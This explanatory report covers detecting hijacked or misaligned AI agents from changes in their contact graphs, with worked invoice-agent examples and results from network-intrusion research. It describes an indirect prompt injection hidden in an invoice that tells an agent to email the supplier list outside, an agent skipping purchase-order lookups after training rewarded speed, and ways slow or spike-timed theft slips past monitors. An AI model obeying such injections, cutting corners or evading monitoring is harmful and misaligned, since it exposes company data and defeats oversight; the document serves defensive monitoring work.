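# Detecting rogue AI agents from changes in whom they contact and about what

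## What is an interaction graph, and what could it reveal about an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, messages and accounts to carry out a task. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. Each time an agent calls a tool, opens a database or writes to a person, the surrounding software can log the contact. These logs form an interaction graph, a network whose nodes are agents, people, tools and data stores, and whose edges are the contacts between them.

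An operator who knows an agent's usual contacts may notice when they change. The change could mean that an outsider has taken over the agent, or that the agent is pursuing aims nobody gave it. Security teams have long monitored employees' accounts and office computers this way, with mixed results.

The question became pressing in 2026 because many companies were by then using AI agents, and the agents often acted out of scope. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen this happen, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the means of noticing such behavior had not kept up with what the models could do.

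### The invoice agent and its graph

Suppose an agent handles incoming invoices at a mid-sized company. On an ordinary weekday, about 200 invoices arrive by email. The agent fetches each one from the mail gateway, looks up the supplier's bank details and the matching purchase order in the supplier database, and enters the payment in the ledger. In about ten cases, the amounts on the invoice and purchase order disagree, so the agent sends a chat message to a clerk instead of entering the payment.

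The graph has five nodes: the agent, the mail gateway, the supplier database, the ledger and the clerk. An edge runs from the agent to each of the other four. In a day, the agent fetches from the gateway 200 times, reads the database 200 times without writing to it, makes 190 ledger entries and sends the clerk ten messages. It writes to nobody outside the company, which is also part of the pattern.

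In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) formally define the graph as G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and tools and E is the set of directed edges between them. Each edge has a timestamp and holds the message, the arguments that the agent passed to a tool, and the reply. They first use the system's configuration to build a static graph of every path the design allows, then build a dynamic graph of the contacts that actually take place.

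The static graph is close to what security staff would call a declared baseline, which is the operator's list of the contacts an agent may make. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), US guidance for developers of highly capable agents, recommends such a list for network access wherever possible. If the invoice agent opens the payroll database, which is not on its list, the operator can tell that something is wrong without using statistics. The list does not stop the agent by itself, and He and colleagues note that real systems often fail to enforce permissions on tools. Statistics are useful when a contact is allowed but unusual. Suppose the list lets the agent correct suppliers' bank details, but in six months it has never done so. The first correction would break no rule, but it would probably deserve a look.

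What the graph can reveal depends on what counts as a node. An email to a stranger adds a new node and a new edge if every correspondent is a node, but if the mail gateway is a single node, the email is one more contact with the gateway and the graph's shape doesn't change.

Researchers differ in what they use as nodes. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses only agents, and treats each agent's role, memory and tools as attributes. The invoice agent works alone, so it would be a single node with no edges. This kind of graph is better suited to teams of agents that exchange messages. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) makes every tool call a node. One kind of edge joins each call to the next. Another joins two calls when the arguments of the later one contain the first 50 characters of the reply to the earlier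 one, or any of that reply's first five words that is longer than four characters. This matching rule is crude, but it can show where data went. If a supplier's account number appeared near the start of a database reply and then in an outgoing email, an edge would join the lookup to the email. A count of contacts per tool would not show that link.

### Contact data and message content

A full log entry for one contact records who contacted whom, when, how much data passed between them, and what it was about. The first three items are contact data, roughly what a telephone bill contains, and the last is message content. For example, if the invoice agent sent one short query to the supplier database at 9:14 to get a particular supplier's bank details, the request for those details is content and the rest is contact data.

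Companies often record whom an agent contacts but not what the contact is about. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, lists the fields for a log of AI activity. When an agent searches a data store, the log must name the operation and, where applicable, the data source. The standard also recommends recording the server's address. Recording the text of the query and the documents retrieved is optional, and the standard warns that the query may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any logging tool that captures prompts and replies to let operators turn the capture off, and lists data privacy as the first reason. A company that never changes the defaults may therefore have a fairly complete list of an agent's contacts but almost no record of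 what they were about.

One of the test cases that He and colleagues built, an email assistant made up of several agents, shows what a detector can miss without message content or tool arguments. In normal work, a classifier agent passes some messages to a responder agent, which answers them through the mail tool. In the attack, a malicious email tricks the classifier into passing it to the responder, which then sends out false information in the user's name. Legitimate mail follows the same sequence of nodes. The monitor caught the attack by using content and the arguments passed to the tool, which revealed the instructions planted in the email and the recipient's unauthorised address, and supported a judgement that the message should have gone to a different agent.

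Google's commercial detector has the same dependence. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service covers only agents whose logs include the text of prompts and responses, and other agents do not appear in its list. Some options fall between using the full text and using none of it. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents inside companies, compares a graph whose edges carry little more than time, channel and step number with one that adds a summary of the text and labels for authority, permission and provenance. A detector can also use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers.

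### Compromised agents and misaligned agents

A compromised agent is one that an outsider steers. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in an invoice, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to email the supplier list to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent did its job properly before the attack, so the operator has a good record to compare with the new behaviour. If the agent obeys, it writes to an address it has never used before, and the message contains far more data than usual.

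A misaligned agent pursues aims or uses means that its operator did not want, without any outside attacker being involved. Suppose training rewarded the invoice model for closing cases quickly, and from its first day it has entered a quarter of its payments without looking up the purchase order. The log would contain 150 lookups for every 200 invoices, and a detector trained on this log would treat that rate as normal. If a later update fixed the fault, the detector would flag the rise to 200 lookups as an anomaly.

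NIST's notice makes the same distinction, separating attacks through hostile data and models with deliberately placed backdoors from uncompromised models that still cause harm, for instance by satisfying the letter of a goal while missing its purpose. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" more narrowly, as a significant action that neither the operator nor any adversary directed, which excludes an agent obeying an injected prompt. Their examples include unauthorised communication with outside parties, which would add an edge to the graph, and unauthorised financial transactions, which the invoice agent could carry out over the ledger edge it uses all day.

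In everyday use, the word "rogue" covers both compromised and misaligned agents. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes rogue agents in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the same category as including both compromised and misaligned agents that appear legitimate. Google Cloud defines a rogue agent as one that abandons its declared role, bypasses guardrails or departs from its instructions, whatever the cause. That is reasonable for a product that can observe only behaviour. But the cause determines whether there is an earlier good state to compare with, and many detectors assume there is. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* presents a detector that learns its scoring function from graphs of runs that no one attacked, then scores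 each agent in a new run. A developer can produce such runs for prompt injection by leaving out the attack, but has no equivalent way to get a clean run from a misaligned model.

The contrast has exceptions. An attacker who poisoned the training data may have compromised the agent before it was deployed. A misaligned agent may behave well for months until a new tool or a wider task gives it an opportunity to misbehave, and then its contacts could change sharply. If an agent has no period of known good behavior, the operator can compare it with a peer group of other agents in the same role. This helps if one agent behaves unusually, but much less if all the peers run on the same model and share the fault.

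### How to state what a detector achieves

Five terms recur in the research, and the invoice agent can illustrate each of them with invented figures.

- A baseline is a statistical model of an agent's normal contacts and their content, learned from past records: over 60 working days the agent read the supplier database 200 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10.
- An anomaly score is a number for how far an observed contact or agent departs from the baseline: a day with 260 reads lies six standard deviations above the average and might score 6.
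- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags: 20 flagged out of 1,000 harmless sessions make 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: if the detector also flags five sessions that really were bad, five of its 25 alarms are right, which is 20%.
- AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one: at 0.9 it ranks nine such pairs in ten correctly, and at 0.5 it does no better than a coin.

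The 2% and the 20% describe the same detector on the same sessions. They differ so much because harmless sessions vastly outnumber bad ones. Both figures also depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many alarms a security team will face each day.

### Three assumptions

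The method works only if the agent's normal behaviour is regular, harmful behaviour changes whom it contacts or what they communicate about, and harmless changes are few enough for someone to check.

Regularity is plausible for the invoice agent, which does the same thing 200 times a day, but less so for an agent that takes on whatever its user asks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, points out that an agent may choose steps no one specified and open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. To judge such a contact, a security team may need to know the agent's assignment and whose permissions it used. Pogorelec reports a survey by the security company Abnormal AI in which nearly half of the respondents called their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, though about two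 in five rated them very or extremely effective.

The assumption that harm alters the record holds for the stolen supplier list, where both the recipient and the volume are new. It is less reliable when a forged invoice leads an agent to enter a fraudster's account number in the ledger. The agent makes its usual contacts in their usual order, so contact data would not show the fraud. The content differs by only a couple of dozen characters, and an embedding of the ledger entry might hardly change, since one account number means much the same as another.

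The everyday difficulty is that an agent's interactions also change for harmless reasons, such as new suppliers, month-end accounting, or a newer model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. This may produce no error and break no explicit policy, but it is unusual, and the same series of calls could come from a manager taking stock or a thief copying the catalogue. At the design stage, He et al. considered treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as a potential attack, but rejected the idea because it would cause too many false alarms. Instead, they had a language model infer likely abuses from each agent's abilities and permissions, and security experts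 then corrected the list.

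## How does a record of normal contacts become an alarm?

To turn logs into alarms, the operator collects them, chooses the length of the time window, builds the graph, fits the baseline, scores new contacts and sets a threshold. Researchers developed most of these methods on company networks, where the nodes are user accounts and computers, but the calculations are the same when a node is an AI agent.

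### From logs to a graph

*Detecting Lateral Movement in Enterprise Computer Networks with Unsupervised Graph AI*, by Bowman, Laprade and colleagues, starts from login records that most companies already keep. It turns them into a graph whose edges join the account in each record, the address of the machine the login came from and the service the account logged in to.

The logs of AI agents can be used in the same way, but each agent needs its own name. If twenty agents share one service account, they appear as a single node with the contacts of all twenty, so a contact that is unusual for one agent may be normal for the node.

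Researchers also leave some records out, which creates blind spots. *Scan statistics for the online detection of locally anomalous subgraphs* (Neil, 2011) uses a graph built from a month of traffic at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Neil removed the machines that scan the network for security holes, because they contact almost everything. That cut the number of three-step paths from 30 trillion to about 1.5 billion, which made the later calculations practical, but the detector would miss an intruder on one of those machines. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) covers only people's accounts, because the researchers wanted to study people. An AI agent running under a machine account would not appear in such a graph.

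The time window determines what counts as one observation. Hawryluk and colleagues count how many different systems each account logs in to per hour, while Neil examines half an hour at a time. Other methods score each contact as it arrives and use a window only to select past records for the baseline.

### How surprising is one contact?

The simplest baseline is a count of past contacts. Suppose another company has an invoice agent that splits many payments across several ledger accounts. In its last 1,000 contacts, it reached the ledger 600 times, the mail gateway 300 times, the supplier database 99 times and the personnel system once. It could reach 50 systems in total.

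The share of past contacts that went to a destination is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next one will go there. But this estimate is zero for any destination the agent has never contacted, as if contacting it were impossible. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding one imaginary contact to each of the 50 destinations, which raises the total from 1,000 contacts to 1,050. The rarity score, or surprise, is then −log₂ p, where p is the smoothed probability. It is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the contact was half as likely.

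| Destination | Past contacts | Smoothed probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 600 | 601/1,050 | 0.8 bits |
| Mail gateway | 300 | 301/1,050 | 1.8 bits |
| Supplier database | 99 | 100/1,050 | 3.4 bits |
| Personnel system | 1 | 2/1,050 | 9.0 bits |
| Any system never contacted | 0 | 1/1,050 | 10.0 bits |

The agent's one past contact with the personnel system doubles the estimated probability of another, which lowers the score by only one bit. If the operator sets the alarm at 8 bits, both a second visit to the personnel system and a first visit to the payroll system will trigger it. The agent would need four past visits to the personnel system among its 1,000 contacts before the next one scored below 8 bits. This caution is reasonable because the one past visit may itself have been a mistake or an attack, but it is a nuisance if the agent legitimately needs to check a staff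 record every few days.

How much one visit counts depends on the smoothing. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, in *Network-wide anomaly detection via the Dirichlet process*, use a more general formula:

p(x) = (α F₀(x) + n(x)) / (α + n)

Here n is the number of past contacts, n(x) is the number that involved x, F₀(x) is the share the operator would have guessed for x before seeing any data, and α is the weight of that guess, measured in contacts. The table above uses α = 50 and F₀ = 1/50. With α = 5, the personnel system scores 9.8 bits and a new destination 13.3, so one past visit lowers the score by 3.5 bits instead of 1 bit.

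The value of α also sets the probability that the agent's next contact is with a new destination. In the table, 46 destinations have no past contacts. Each has a probability of 1/1,050, but together they make up 4.4%, or about one contact in 23. That is far too high for an agent that has used four systems in 1,000 contacts. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy therefore score a contact by its p-value, the total probability of all outcomes at least as unlikely as the one that occurred. For a new destination, the p-value is 0.044 with α at 50 and 0.0046 with α at 5. A p-value of 0.044 would hardly justify an alarm, even though the same contact scores 10 bits.

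They also fit the model in the other direction, learning which computers usually contact each destination. This helps with a source that routinely contacts many destinations, such as an agent that hands out work to others. One computer that the attackers used in a security exercise at Los Alamos contacted 534 machines over the period of the data, 296 of them as part of the attack. A model of its outgoing contacts would have shown only a busy machine that often reaches new destinations, but it rarely appeared in the records of the machines it reached.

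### Comparing an agent with its peers

If the invoice agent opens the personnel system for the first time, its own history is little help in judging whether this is part of the job. Other invoice agents may have done it many times. The operator can include their records in the formula above by setting F₀ to the peer group's share of contacts with each destination, instead of giving every destination an equal share.

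Suppose the peers send 10% of their contacts to the personnel system, to check staff expense claims. With α at 50, the agent's first visit then scores 7.7 bits, below the alarm threshold of 8. If the peers go there only once in 10,000 contacts, the same first visit scores 17.7 bits. Once that visit enters the baseline, a second one scores only 10.0 bits, because the agent's own single contact now outweighs the peers' record. It is better to keep a flagged contact out of the baseline until someone has checked it.

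Turcotte, Moore and colleagues, in *Poisson Factorization for Peer-Based Anomaly Detection*, propose a combination of this kind as future work. The method they tested is adapted from film recommendation software. It gives each user u a short list of numbers θᵤ and each machine i a list βᵢ, and the dot product θᵤ · βᵢ is the expected number of contacts between them. Users who log in to similar machines end up with similar lists, so the expected number is fairly high for a machine that a user has never visited but similar users visit often. Nobody has to define the peer groups. The method runs separately for the machines users log in to and the programs they run, so two users can be peers in one activity and not in the other. It is weak on machines that only one person uses, and would presumably be just as weak on a tool that only one agent uses.

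*A Graph Embedding Approach to User Behavior Anomaly Detection* (Modell, Larson and colleagues, 2022) places each user at a point in a 12-dimensional space, so that users of the same resources lie close together. When a user opens a resource, the anomaly score is the distance from that user to the closest person who has opened it before. For an AI agent, opening a folder that a nearby colleague uses would score near zero, and opening one that only the legal department uses would score high.

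In this scheme, the user's own earlier visit counts as a past visit at distance zero. One such visit removes the alarm entirely, whereas it lowers the rarity score by only one bit. Security staff therefore don't get repeated alarms about the same harmless habit, but if they wrongly dismiss the first alarm about an intruder, they won't get a second one for that resource.

Bowman and colleagues also predict contacts from position in the graph. In their example, Alice works in human resources but has never logged in to that department's mail server. Since her other contacts resemble those of her colleagues, the model should give her first login there a high probability. On Los Alamos records with labelled attacks, this method raised about a fifth as many false alarms as a rule that flagged every first contact, and it caught more of the attack.

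How employees are grouped into peers may matter less than one would expect. Hawryluk and colleagues modelled hourly login counts for 7,504 employees of one company and raised an alarm whenever a count exceeded the model's 99% prediction range. With one model for everyone at all hours, 1.10% of observations triggered an alarm. Adjusting for the hour and day of the week cut this to 0.70%, as did grouping staff by department without adjusting for time. The lowest rate, 0.57%, came from a model that used time, login type and peer groups found by an algorithm, but using departments instead gave 0.60%. Over the seven test days, the drop from 1.10% to 0.57% would remove roughly 2,300 of 4,800 alarms. Nobody knew which logins, if any, were malicious, so the experiment can't show whether the removed alarms were all false.

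### A familiar contact about an unfamiliar subject

The invoice agent from the first company normally writes to its clerk only about amounts that don't match. One afternoon it asks her to type in the one-time code the bank has just sent to her phone. The recipient, hour and length of the message are all ordinary, so contact data gives no reason for an alarm, but the subject is new.

To detect this, the operator can compute an embedding for each past message on the edge and average them to find the edge's centre. The content distance of a new message is

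d = 1 − cos(m, c)

where m is the embedding of the message, c is the centre, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. Suppose past messages to the clerk lie 0.12 from the centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the request for the code lies at 0.48, it is nine standard deviations above the average.

The comparison should use the history of that edge. A company's treasury agent may discuss one-time codes with the bank's help desk every day, so a baseline pooled across all messages might make the request to the clerk look normal. But many edges have little history. At ten messages a day, the clerk's edge has 600 examples after 60 working days, but an edge that the agent has used only once has no meaningful centre, and the operator would have to use the centre of the same edge for the agent's peers.

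An average is also misleading when an edge carries two subjects. If the clerk also receives month-end summaries, the average lies between the summaries and the queries, so both look slightly odd. Measuring the distance to the most similar past message solves this, but then one bad message in the history makes every later copy look normal. Modell and colleagues suggest using the kth nearest neighbour when past contacts may be contaminated, and this should work for messages too. With k at 5, a request for a code would look normal only after five similar requests.

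A long message can also hide a change of subject. One sentence about a bank code in a three-page summary will barely change the embedding of the whole text. The operator can score each paragraph separately and keep the largest distance, but longer messages are then more likely to set off a false alarm.

### Scan statistics

A hijacked agent may make several contacts that are each only a little unusual. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy combine such evidence with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over a computer's edges, where p is each edge's p-value, and compares the total with what chance would produce. If three independent edges each have a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value is about 0.006.

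Busy edges need a correction first, because the rarest of many contacts will look rare even when all of them are normal. If an edge carries 200 normal contacts, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.001 or lower is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, so a lowest p-value of 0.001 on that edge is unremarkable.

Scan statistics extend the idea to every neighbourhood in the graph. The detector slides a window along the timeline, measures how busy each neighbourhood is compared with its own past, and keeps the most extreme result. Priebe and colleagues applied this to the email of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A basic version of the formula is

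S(t) = maxᵥ (Nᵥ(t) − mean of Nᵥ) / (standard deviation of Nᵥ)

where Nᵥ(t) is the number of messages around person v in week t, and the mean and standard deviation come from the weeks before. If the group around one manager usually exchanges 40 messages a week, with a standard deviation of 5, then a week with 70 messages scores 6. An increase of 30 messages would be invisible in the total for a large company.

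Neil wanted to catch intruders who move from machine to machine, so he scanned two shapes, the star and the path. A star is all the edges leaving one node, and it becomes busy when an intruder probes many machines from one machine. A path is a chain of three edges, each starting where the last one ended. Neil, Hash and colleagues (2013) later published the work as a journal article under the same title.

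His score for a shape γ in one window is a likelihood ratio:

λ = −2 log [ L(usual settings) / max L(altered settings) ]

L is the probability of the observed traffic under the model. In the simplest model, each edge switches between idle and active from minute to minute, and the "usual settings" are the switching rates from past data. The altered settings allow edges to become active at a higher rate. If the higher rate fits the last half hour of traffic much better, λ is large. Neil treats the edges as independent, so the score of a path is the sum of the scores of its three edges. Stars can have many more edges than paths and therefore higher totals, so he converts each λ into a p-value. The scan statistic is the smallest p-value in the window. A half-hour window contained about 300 million paths, and a 48-core machine could test them all in under five seconds.

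A path scan could suit a team of AI agents, where an instruction planted in an email might pass from the agent that reads mail to a planner, then to the agent that makes payments. But the assumption that edges are independent is harder to defend for such a team. When many invoices arrive, the mail, database and ledger edges all become busy at once, so adding their scores counts one cause three times. Neil already excludes paths that go back and forth between the same two machines, because requests and replies are correlated.

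Even at Los Alamos, 55% of the edges averaged less than one active minute a day, too little data to fit a model for each. Neil gave these edges a single shared model, based on the 1,000 busiest of them so that it would not be oversensitive. As a result, a real increase on the quietest edges presumably has to be larger to count as unusual.

### Graph autoencoders

An autoencoder is a learned model that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. It rebuilds common patterns more accurately than rare ones, so a large rebuilding error suggests an anomaly. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied this to graphs with a detector named DOMINANT, which researchers have since tried on the traces of AI agents.

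DOMINANT takes two tables as input. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The attribute matrix X describes each node, for instance by an agent's role, its message count and the average embedding of what it writes. The encoder is a graph neural network, a learned model that combines each node's data with its neighbours' to produce a short list of numbers zᵢ for each node i.

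Two decoders then work from these lists. One rebuilds the attributes, and the other rebuilds the links. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the link decoder's formula as Â = σ(ZZᵀ). The detector multiplies the lists of two nodes together, and the function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Nodes with similar lists get a predicted link close to 1. The product is the same in both directions, so this decoder can't distinguish an agent calling the payment tool from the tool calling the agent.

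Training reduces the total error over the whole graph. Each node's anomaly score is its own part of the remaining error, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) writes as

score(i) = (1 − α) ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖ + α ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the node's links and the second is the error in its attributes. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in the smoothing formula.

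Suppose an invoice agent has links to mail, suppliers and the ledger but not to personnel, so its row is 1, 1, 1, 0, and the decoder returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1. Each entry is off by 0.1, and the link error is 0.2. If the agent then opens the personnel system and the decoder still returns 0.1 for that link, the link error rises to 0.92. If the attribute error stays at 0.3 and the two errors have equal weight, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.61.

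The version of *DOMINANT* in PyGOD, a public software library, weights the two error terms equally by default, but this balances them only if both errors have a similar scale. If the attributes include a long embedding, their errors may be many times larger than the link errors, and the score would then depend almost entirely on content.

Recent detectors keep this design and change the details. *TERGAD* (2026) uses a language model's embeddings to help rebuild the attributes, which brings in more of the text's meaning. *FoundAna* (2026) sums a node's link errors only over its actual neighbours. If an agent stops checking purchase orders, the missing link therefore adds nothing to the link part of its score, whereas DOMINANT counts it.

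All three produce a score per node, so they are poorly suited to detecting a single bad message. If the invoice agent makes 600 contacts in a day and its attributes include the average embedding of their content, one request for a bank code moves that average only 1/600 of the way toward the request's embedding. The request would show clearly in the content distance on the clerk's edge.

### Where to set the threshold

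Each of these methods produces numbers, and someone has to decide which ones a person should check. For the second invoice agent, a threshold of 9.5 bits would flag only destinations it had never contacted. A threshold of 8.5 bits would also flag every visit to the personnel system. An agent that makes 600 contacts a day and visits the personnel system once in every 1,000 contacts would then raise about three alarms in a five-day week, and a company with 100 such agents would have about 300 a week to check.

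Modell and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold according to how many alarms investigators can handle. They scored 5,936,732 visits by Microsoft employees to internal document sites over 28 days, and 81.9% were repeat visits with a score of zero. Flagging every visit that scored above zero, which means every first visit, would have produced more than a million alarms, or about 38,000 a day. A threshold of 0.75 would have produced 19,368, or about 690 a day. They had no labelled attacks to test against, so they compared the scores with another sign of unusual behaviour, visits to a site that nobody else in the employee's part of the organisation had used. These visits tended to score high. This supports using the score to measure how much an employee's behaviour differs from that of their peers, but it doesn't show how many of the 690 alarms a day would be worth reading.

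Neil sets the alarm threshold by simulating ten days of normal traffic from the fitted models, merging consecutive alarms on the same path, and taking the tenth smallest p-value. This gives about one false alarm a day, but the actual rate depends on how well the simulated traffic matches the network's, and he acknowledges that the models do not describe the data completely.

Bowman and colleagues raise an alarm when the predicted probability of a login is below 10%. They trained the predictor on equal numbers of real links and random unlinked pairs, but in a real network nearly all possible pairs are unlinked, so the 10% is best read as a point on a scale rather than the actual chance of the login. By default, PyGOD assumes that 10% of nodes are anomalous and sets its threshold to match, so an operator who fits it to 200 agents will get 20 suspects whether or not anything is wrong.

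One threshold rarely suits all agents. The second invoice agent averages about 1.4 bits per contact. A research agent that opens a new website at every step might score 10 bits or more each time, so a company-wide limit of 9.5 would flag nearly everything it does. Setting each agent's limit from its own past scores works better, though the research agent's limit may have to be so high that its contacts alone never trigger an alarm.

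### Window length and the order of the data

A window works best when it is about as long as the misbehaviour. Suppose a thief uses the first invoice agent to make 30 extra lookups in the supplier database within five minutes. The agent normally makes about two in that time, so the burst is obvious in a five-minute window. It raises the daily total, which averages 200 with a standard deviation of 10, by only three standard deviations. A more patient thief could take eight extra records a day, which would raise each day's expected total by less than one standard deviation. Over 30 days, the 240 extra lookups would come to more than four standard deviations of the 30-day total, assuming the days vary independently, but by then the thief would already have the records.

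Operators can run several windows at the same time, though each adds false alarms. Fixed windows can also split a burst in two, so Neil moves his half-hour window forward ten minutes at a time.

The order of the training data matters because a detector in use can learn only from the past. Suppose the last 30 of an agent's 1,000 logged contacts are an attacker's visits to the personnel system, which the agent had never contacted before. If a researcher trains the rarity score on the first 800 contacts, the first malicious visit scores 9.7 bits. If they shuffle the log before splitting it, about 24 of the attacker's visits land in the training data, and the rest score only about 5 bits each. Shuffling can also make a detector look better than it is, by letting it learn from harmless contacts that came after the ones it is tested on.

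The studies above mostly judge contacts using only earlier data. Bowman and colleagues trained on 40 days without reported attacks and tested on 18 days with them. Their filters removed nearly 40% of the false alarms, but they designed the filters after studying the results on the test days, so this reduction may not carry over to another network. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy score contacts in sequence, but they set α for each computer to the number of others that had contacted it by the end of the period, which they assume an operator could find beforehand.

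Several of these tests don't cover newcomers. Turcotte and colleagues removed users and machines that first appeared in the test month. Hawryluk and colleagues removed users with fewer than ten observations in the training period, and Bowman and colleagues' model can't score an account without a history. A company that launches new agents every week would constantly have agents without a history, and would have to compare each one with its peers' baseline at first.

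After launch, the operator has to decide how quickly the baseline should follow the agent as its work changes. Modell and colleagues recalculate their map of users every day, and note that old contacts can fade or drop out. Fast updating can make a detector less sensitive, as Neil saw in an earlier one at Los Alamos. Its designers let the running average rise quickly and fall slowly to avoid repeated alarms about regular spikes in traffic. The average then stayed close to the height of the spikes, so the detector missed anything smaller that happened between them. The same could happen with an invoice agent that has a rush at every month-end, and a thief could copy suppliers' records in the middle of the month without exceeding the raised average.

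## How well has this worked against stolen accounts and network intruders?

A compromised AI agent is much like a stolen account, because it behaves legitimately until someone else starts directing it. Researchers have tested contact baselines on stolen accounts for more than a decade, using data from company logins, email and social networks. Detectors that looked only for rare contacts raised too many alarms to be useful. The more successful ones also looked for something an attacker would probably have to do, such as use a second person's password or send the same message from many accounts.

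### Most rare logins are harmless

An intruder who breaks into one office computer usually has to move to others to reach anything valuable. Security staff call this lateral movement. The intruder is unlikely to follow the routes employees normally take, so a login between two machines that rarely connect looks like a promising sign of an intrusion.

In *Latte* (2018), Liu, Stokes and colleagues tested this sign on Microsoft's own network. They weighted each connection by the share of the past 90 days on which it had occurred, and scored every two-step path by multiplying its two weights. A path got the lowest possible score, 1/90 × 1/90 or about 0.00012, if each of its connections had occurred on only one day. A professional tester played the intruder. On the second day of the exercise, the tester's paths had the lowest possible score, but so did tens of millions of the other 264 million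 paths. On the third day, the tester reused a connection from the first day, and the paths that contained it ranked about 220 millionth.

A second detector made the scores usable. It searched the logs for signs that someone had started a program on another machine remotely, such as a new service appearing just after a remote login. It raised 45 alerts on the second day, and the tester caused two of them. When Liu and colleagues looked only at paths through machines with such an alert, the tester's two paths ranked above all the others.

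They call this evidence "not conclusive", which is fair for one exercise on one network. Their settings would also miss an intruder who waits more than two hours between steps. They removed machines with 10,000 or more connections to keep the graph manageable, so they would miss an intruder who goes through one of those machines too.

Rarity worked better when the investigator already knew of one infected machine. Liu and colleagues had records of a real attack on an unnamed organisation, in which the intruder moved through four computers in just over an hour. When the search started from the first computer, the malicious path ranked first of 22,793 paths. When it started from the second, the next malicious path ranked 15th of 28,219. A contact graph may therefore be better for tracing where a hijacked agent has been than for detecting the hijack.

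More elaborate models of rarity helped somewhat. Bowman and colleagues' login predictor caught 85% of malicious logins with a false positive rate of 0.9%, which would still mean 36 false alarms a day on a network with 4,000 daily logins.

### Working out who started a login

The most thorough attempt to solve this problem comes from the file-storage company Dropbox. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) first found that flagging every login along a connection not seen in recent history would have produced over 24,000 alerts in 15 months, or about 1,600 a month, even after they had removed most of the routine traffic. Some alerts came from on-call employees repairing machines they seldom used. Others came from new staff, people back from a long holiday, and people who needed a service unusual for their role.

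Their detector, Hopper, looks for sequences of logins in which a user switches to another person's credentials and then reaches a machine that was closed to the first user. Someone who takes over an employee's laptop usually wants data that the employee can't open, and has to do both of these things to get it.

Intruders who use stolen accounts are hard to detect because a login record identifies the account but not the person using it. Suppose an intruder controls Alice's laptop and uses it to log in to a shared server as Alice. The intruder finds Bob's credentials there and uses them to log in from the shared server to the server that manages permissions. The record of that last login shows only that Bob's account connected from one server to another, which may be normal for Bob.

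Hopper works backwards from that record. It finds every login that arrived at the shared server in the previous 24 hours, the longest session Dropbox allows, and treats each one as a possible cause. It repeats the search from each of those logins until it reaches the start of the path. If the path starts at a laptop, Hopper attributes the path to the laptop's owner. If it starts at a server, Hopper uses the account name in the first login.

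There are three possible results:

- Every login on the path used the credentials of the person who started it. Hopper ignores the path.
- Only Alice had logged in to the shared server that day, so she must have switched to Bob's credentials. Hopper raises an alarm if the path reaches any machine that Alice has not used in the past 30 days.
- Both Alice and Bob had logged in to the shared server, and either could have caused the last step. Hopper again checks whether the path reaches a machine that is new to Alice, and if so it gives the path an anomaly score.

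The score uses three counts of days from the past month: days on which people used the rarest connection before the switch, days on which they used the rarest connection from the switch onwards, and days on which any path joined the first machine to the last. For each count, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that were more common, then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 90%, 95% and 99% of past paths on the three counts would score 0.85. Hopper raises an alarm if the path scores at least as high as one of the most suspicious paths of the past 30 days. The number of paths in that comparison list depends on how many alarms the security team can handle, and a budget of five a day gives a list of 150.

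Hopper uses rarity only to settle doubtful cases. Much of the doubt arises because logs don't record which login led to which. An operator of AI agents could avoid some of it by labeling every contact with the original task and user, including contacts that one agent makes at another's request.

### Hopper's results

Dropbox's records covered 784 million logins by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines, from January 2019 to April 2020. Most of these were print jobs or side effects of Windows rather than someone logging in to a machine, and removing them left about 19.5 million. Of those, 16 million came from around 30 automated connections, which the security team checked and approved as low-risk. Removing these as well left about 3.5 million logins, with a median of 4,098 a day.

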